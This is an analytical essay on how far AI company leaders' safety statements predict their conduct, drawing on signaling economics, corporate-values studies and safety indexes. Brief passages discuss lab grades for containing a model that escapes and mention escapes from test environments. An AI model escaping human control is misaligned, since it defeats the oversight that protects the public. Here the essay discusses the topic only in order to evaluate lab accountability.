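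Karpf's theory predicts that business will take priority over safety when the two conflict on a major decision. His main evidence is Anthropic's share listing. He wrote that Amodei was very worried in September, but not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November.

The listing partly supports Karpf. Shareholders now expect growth, and Amodei took on this pressure while warning about commercial pressure. But selling shares doesn't itself make a model more dangerous, and someone who believed in Anthropic's mission could want the money to advance it. The listing also forced the company to publish a prospectus with many facts it might otherwise have kept private.

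A comparison with OpenAI shows that Karpf's test is weak evidence of how worried a chief executive is. According to the commentary on 凤凰网, Altman said on the day of Amodei's September essay that OpenAI would not go public that year, because the time wasn't right during a controversy about AI safety. By Karpf's standard, Altman should be the more worried of the two, yet Karpf trusts him less. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, including weak demand for their shares.

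The November delay is a problem for Karpf, who was writing before it happened. Anthropic held back its next training run without being prompted by a law, an incident or a promise from any competitor. Karpf could answer, perhaps correctly, that the delay was good for the company's reputation and evidently didn't hurt its shares. But if self-interest explains both speeding up and slowing down, the theory doesn't predict which a company will do. Anyone who holds it would have to say in advance what would count against it.

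January offers a chance to test Karpf's view that commercial interest drives Anthropic's decisions. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay in training if its safety work goes badly. If that happens and a competitor has meanwhile released a clearly better model, Karpf should expect Anthropic to start training anyway. If Anthropic waited another three months and lost customers, he would have to concede that something besides commercial interest was driving the decision.

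Alexander wouldn't necessarily disagree with Karpf here. He argues that the leaders are sincerely afraid, and Karpf accepts this about Amodei. Coxon also thought that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were racing regardless. The evidence fits a mix of real fear and competitive pressure better than it fits the view that leaders are only scheming or only following their consciences. Competition decides most of what the companies do about their fears. But exceptions, such as Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, are frequent enough that readers can't assume competition will decide every case.

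### What safety indexes do with leaders' statements

Some organizations try to grade companies on safety systematically, which should leave less room for readers to interpret an essay as they please. The best known of these efforts is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads. A panel of outside experts uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to give each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and planning for existential risks.

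In the 2025 editions, leaders' statements counted directly toward only one of more than thirty indicators, an information-sharing measure of how openly a company's leadership talked about extreme risks. The reviewers graded each area by judgement, so nobody can calculate how much a frank essay raised a company's grade. Some credit makes sense because legislators and the public learn about the dangers partly from such statements. But the credit is for informing people, so an executive could earn all of it without delaying any model's release.

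The institute also used the index to hold leaders to their own words. In the summer of 2025 it pointed out that companies expected to reach human-level AI within the decade, yet none had scored above a D on planning for existential safety. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. This use of the texts is more demanding, because a chief executive who writes that a country of geniuses may arrive in 2027 has given readers a date by which his company should be ready.

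The institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and Aguirre still wants one, so it isn't neutral. The outside panel assigns the grades, but the institute chooses what the panel looks at. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by leaving out leaders' opinions and measuring what each developer discloses about matters such as training data and computing power.

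Another assessor, Guidelight AI Standards, graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that escapes, according to the design company ZURB. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta came last, although Anthropic's chief executive has written the most about losing control of AI. Meta had shown no sign of having a plan. Anthropic may well have a good plan that it hasn't published, which these grades wouldn't reflect.

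A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company that makes a very specific promise and breaks it could face a claim for deceptive marketing. This gives companies a legal reason to keep quiet, and a careful lawyer would cut the promises most useful to an assessor. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, was surprised by how little the labs had said about handling a real escape. He said a lab without a public plan is "winging it".

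## What research on executives' words says about their value as evidence

Arguments about whether Amodei or Altman means what he writes rest mostly on readers' judgement of his character. Economists have studied when to believe someone who may have a reason to mislead. Other researchers have compared what executives in older industries said with what their companies did. They mostly found that stated values predict conduct poorly and that lies are hard to spot from wording alone.

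### When costless words can inform

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender, who faces no penalty for lying, sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose that a product's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company's chief executive also wants stricter rules for more dangerous products, but always prefers them 10 points looser than the regulator does.

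1. If the regulator believed exact reports, the executive would understate the danger by 10 points.
2. The regulator would expect this and add the 10 points back. The executive would then understate the danger even more, and exact reports would soon be useless.
3. A vaguer message can survive. Say the executive calls any product below 70 "fairly safe" and any above it "dangerous". The regulator responds with the average of each range, which is 35 or 85.
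4. At a danger of exactly 70 the executive wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Below 70 the executive prefers the looser rules and above 70 the stricter ones, so there is no reason to lie.

The regulator gets only rough information from the executive. If the two disagreed by 2 points, the executive could honestly use up to five different messages. If they disagreed by 25 points or more, the regulator should ignore whatever the executive says. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender's messages always reveal only the range in which the truth lies, and that under certain assumptions the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people with identical interests can tell each other everything, while people with directly opposed interests can't usefully tell each other anything.

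Vague wording isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty, because an executive whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's may be unable to say anything precise that the reader ought to believe. The same essay can also deserve different amounts of trust from different readers. A lab that wants careful researchers has little reason to mislead them about how careful it is, since they would leave once they found out. But it may have good reason to mislead a legislator about what a strict law would do to its business.

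Lying usually has some downside for the speaker. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from settings where people can lie without consequence to settings where they can withhold information but can't lie. Anthropic's prospectus is fairly close to the end where people can't lie, while an essay on a personal site is much closer to the other end.

### Why a sacrifice can say more

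In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. In his example, applicants in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and those in another are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because the latter find studying easier.

Say employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 on that education to gain 1 in wages, so it isn't worthwhile. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 for the same gain. Employers can therefore tell the groups apart by their education, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

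Education works as a signal because its cost differs between the two groups. If it cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing. The textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* states this condition in terms of net benefit, which must be greater for some kinds of sender than for others.

Even an expensive act can fail to show how much a lab values safety. If two labs would lose the same sales by delaying a model, the delay is worth more to the one that values safety. But a lab with a long lead also loses less by waiting than one with a competitor close behind. A delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 might therefore reflect a comfortable lead, a concern for safety, or both.

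### Proclaimed values and what employees see

If companies live by the values they advertise, their employees should notice. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Value of Corporate Values*, read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that 85% listed values. For the 197 companies whose staff had also answered anonymous surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, they checked whether the advertised values matched the answers.

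The values companies advertised on their websites had almost no relation to employees' answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the correlation was −0.02 for integrity and −0.01 for safety. Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' did, so the mismatch wasn't simply due to the message failing to reach the lower ranks. Companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, so they didn't pick their values at random.

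The safety result is a bit less damning than it looks, because employees rated whether their workplace was physically safe, while the website category also included health, flexibility and work-life balance. Most companies in the wider survey also got high marks for safety, which left little variation to predict. But if advertising safety had been a good guide to how safe employees felt, a link between the two should still have shown up.

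Employees' opinions were more useful. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), a later paper covering 679 companies, looked at how strongly employees agreed that "Management's actions match its words". Listed companies with higher scores tended to have higher profits and market values. The researchers couldn't show that integrity caused the success, but they adjusted for the tendency of contented staff to praise everything.

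A random sample of employees at frontier labs could answer the same question anonymously. Their answers would be better evidence than the statement many employees signed in July 2026, because the sample would include people who did not want to sign anything, and outsiders could compare the labs' scores.

Guiso and colleagues also found that employees of listed companies rated management's integrity lower than employees of similar private companies did. One explanation they discuss is that staff can hear what a chief executive tells shareholders, which may not match what the executive tells staff. Anthropic now has that problem too. But going public didn't seem to reduce integrity at companies that had received venture capital, as Anthropic has.

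### A pledge by 181 companies

In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation. They committed to delivering value to employees, communities and others, not just shareholders.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the signing. It gave the most weight to companies that resembled the signatories in size, finances and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken federal rules. The gap was 14.3 points for labour rules and 10.8 for environmental rules. Signatories didn't improve relative to the other companies after they signed.

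The researchers suggest that some companies may have signed to distract from their records. They also cite a finding that almost none of the chief executives sought board approval before signing, which is odd if they expected the pledge to change how they ran their companies. The AI leaders who endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026 probably didn't consult their boards at length either.

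In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about the same pledge. Companies whose chief executives signed it had better scores from a rating agency for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and signing was associated with better scores later. These companies were also slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

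The ratings are weak evidence, because Raghunandan and Rajgopal found in earlier work that such scores rise with how much a company discloses and have no correlation with how well it obeys the law. Grades of AI labs based on their published documents could have the same flaw. The departures from Russia are stronger evidence, since leaving a country usually means giving up sales. The pledge may have helped a little in predicting how companies would behave in a conspicuous crisis, without indicating that they treated their workers well in an ordinary year.

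Whether an executive chose the subject may also matter. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Chava, Du and Malakar in which companies that discussed the environment more on calls with investors later released less toxic waste. They think one possible reason is that executives on these calls are often answering analysts' questions, so they have less chance to choose a flattering subject. If that is right, a chief executive's answers to a hostile interviewer or a congressional committee deserve more weight than the same words in an essay.

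### Close reading, and BP before the explosion

A speech may also reveal priorities the speaker didn't mean to announce. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Five days earlier, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had spoken at the company's annual meeting. In *CEO speeches and safety culture* (2017), Amernic and Craig closely read that speech and 18 earlier ones. They concluded that Hayward's language promoted efficiency and cost control in a way inconsistent with a lasting safety culture.

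Many readers treat AI leaders' essays this way, paying less attention to what the author says about safety than to what the author dwells on. The method can catch things that a count of the word "safety" would miss. But Amernic and Craig already knew that the executive's rig had blown up, which made warning signs in his earlier words easy to find. Chief executives of oil companies that had no such disaster surely talked a lot about costs too.

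A fairer test would give readers unlabelled speeches from several oil companies and ask them to pick out the companies that later had a serious accident. Until close readers can do this, their reading of Hayward is a plausible account of what went wrong at BP, but weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The same applies to someone who reads Altman's essays after a security failure at OpenAI and concludes that he was always careless.

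### Looking for lies by counting words

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, had a better way of checking their results. They collected transcripts of calls from 2003 to 2007 in which executives discussed quarterly results with investors. If a company later made a serious correction to that quarter's accounts, they labelled its chief executive's statements deceptive, assuming that chief executives know when the accounts are false. They then tested how well a statistical model could predict the label, mostly from how often the executive used certain kinds of words.

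The model did only modestly better than chance. Given one deceptive transcript and one truthful one, it would rank the deceptive one as more suspicious 57 to 63 times out of 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. The figure varied with how serious a correction had to be for a transcript to count as deceptive. Deceptive chief executives used more words of extreme enthusiasm and fewer words of anxiety.

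Even the best of these scores is of little use for accusing anyone of deception. Under the strictest definition, 274 of the 17,150 transcripts of chief executives counted as deceptive. If an investigator had flagged the most suspicious tenth, about 1,740 transcripts, only about 70 of them would have been deceptive and the other 96% would have been false alarms.

It would be a misuse of the research to conclude from these measures that Amodei's gloomier essays are honest and Altman's cheerful 2025 essay is suspicious. An executive hiding false profits has good reason to avoid sounding worried, whereas the head of an AI company may gain something by sounding worried. The researchers also warn that rehearsed speech is much harder to judge, and an author can revise an essay for months. Counting words also ignores their context, so "we are not afraid" and "we are afraid" both score as fear.

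### Putting numbers on an essay and an act

An invented example shows how much difference a costly act can make. Of 200 AI companies, half would delay a product for safety and half wouldn't, so a reader who knows nothing else about one of them should think it 50% likely to be careful.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 careful companies would publish an essay about the importance of safety, and so would 70 of the others. Of the 160 companies with an essay, 90 are careful, so reading a company's essay raises the reader's estimate of the chance that it is careful to only about 56%.

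Suppose also that 40 of the careful companies would do something costly for safety reasons, such as giving up a large contract, but only 5 of the others would. Of the 45 companies that do it, 40 are careful, so the estimate rises to about 89%. The act is much stronger evidence than the essay, even though most careful companies never do it.

With these numbers, silence would also be stronger evidence than an essay, because most companies publish one. Only 10 of the 40 companies that publish nothing are careful, so a company's silence lowers the estimated chance that it is careful from 50% to 25%.

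Further essays may add very little evidence. If each were independent, five would raise the estimate to about 78%. But a company that has published one essay about safety will probably publish others whatever its priorities, so the estimate after five may still be close to 56%.

The estimate for a company that gives up the contract depends heavily on the assumption that only 5 of the less careful companies would do the same. If 20 of them would, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit, the estimate would rise only to 67%. Likewise, the strength of Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as evidence depends heavily on whether it would have done so anyway, for reasons other than safety.

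### What is different about AI

Much of this research concerns statements that no individual was strongly committed to. Committees often write values pages, and a chief executive can sign a group's statement in a minute. Amodei writes his own long essays and has to defend their arguments afterwards, so they probably reveal more about his views than a values page would. The correlations near zero may therefore understate how informative his essays are, though the essays could still be a poor guide to what Anthropic will do.

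Amodei and Pachocki warn that products like their own could cause a catastrophe, whereas the Roundtable's signatories praised their own intentions. None of these studies tested whether executives who admit such dangers behave better than those who don't.

The small number of companies is a bigger obstacle. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could compare 141 signatories with thousands of other firms, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. If researchers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta by how much their leaders stress safety, and then by how safely they behaved, the two rankings would match perfectly one time in 24 by chance. Researchers could study many decisions at each lab instead, but decisions by the same few people aren't independent.

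Researchers could check what executives said about accounts or working conditions because companies restate their accounts and break labour laws fairly often. But no AI system has permanently escaped human control, so nobody can compare what leaders said before such a disaster with what their companies had done to prevent it. Researchers have to use smaller events, such as a delayed launch or an escape from a test environment, and hope that a lab that handles those well would also handle a potential disaster well.

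BP's experience gives some reason to doubt that. According to the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, seven of the company's executives flew out to the Deepwater Horizon to give its crew a special safety award. The rig exploded two hours after the presentation. Even so, the crew may well have deserved the award for avoiding everyday accidents.
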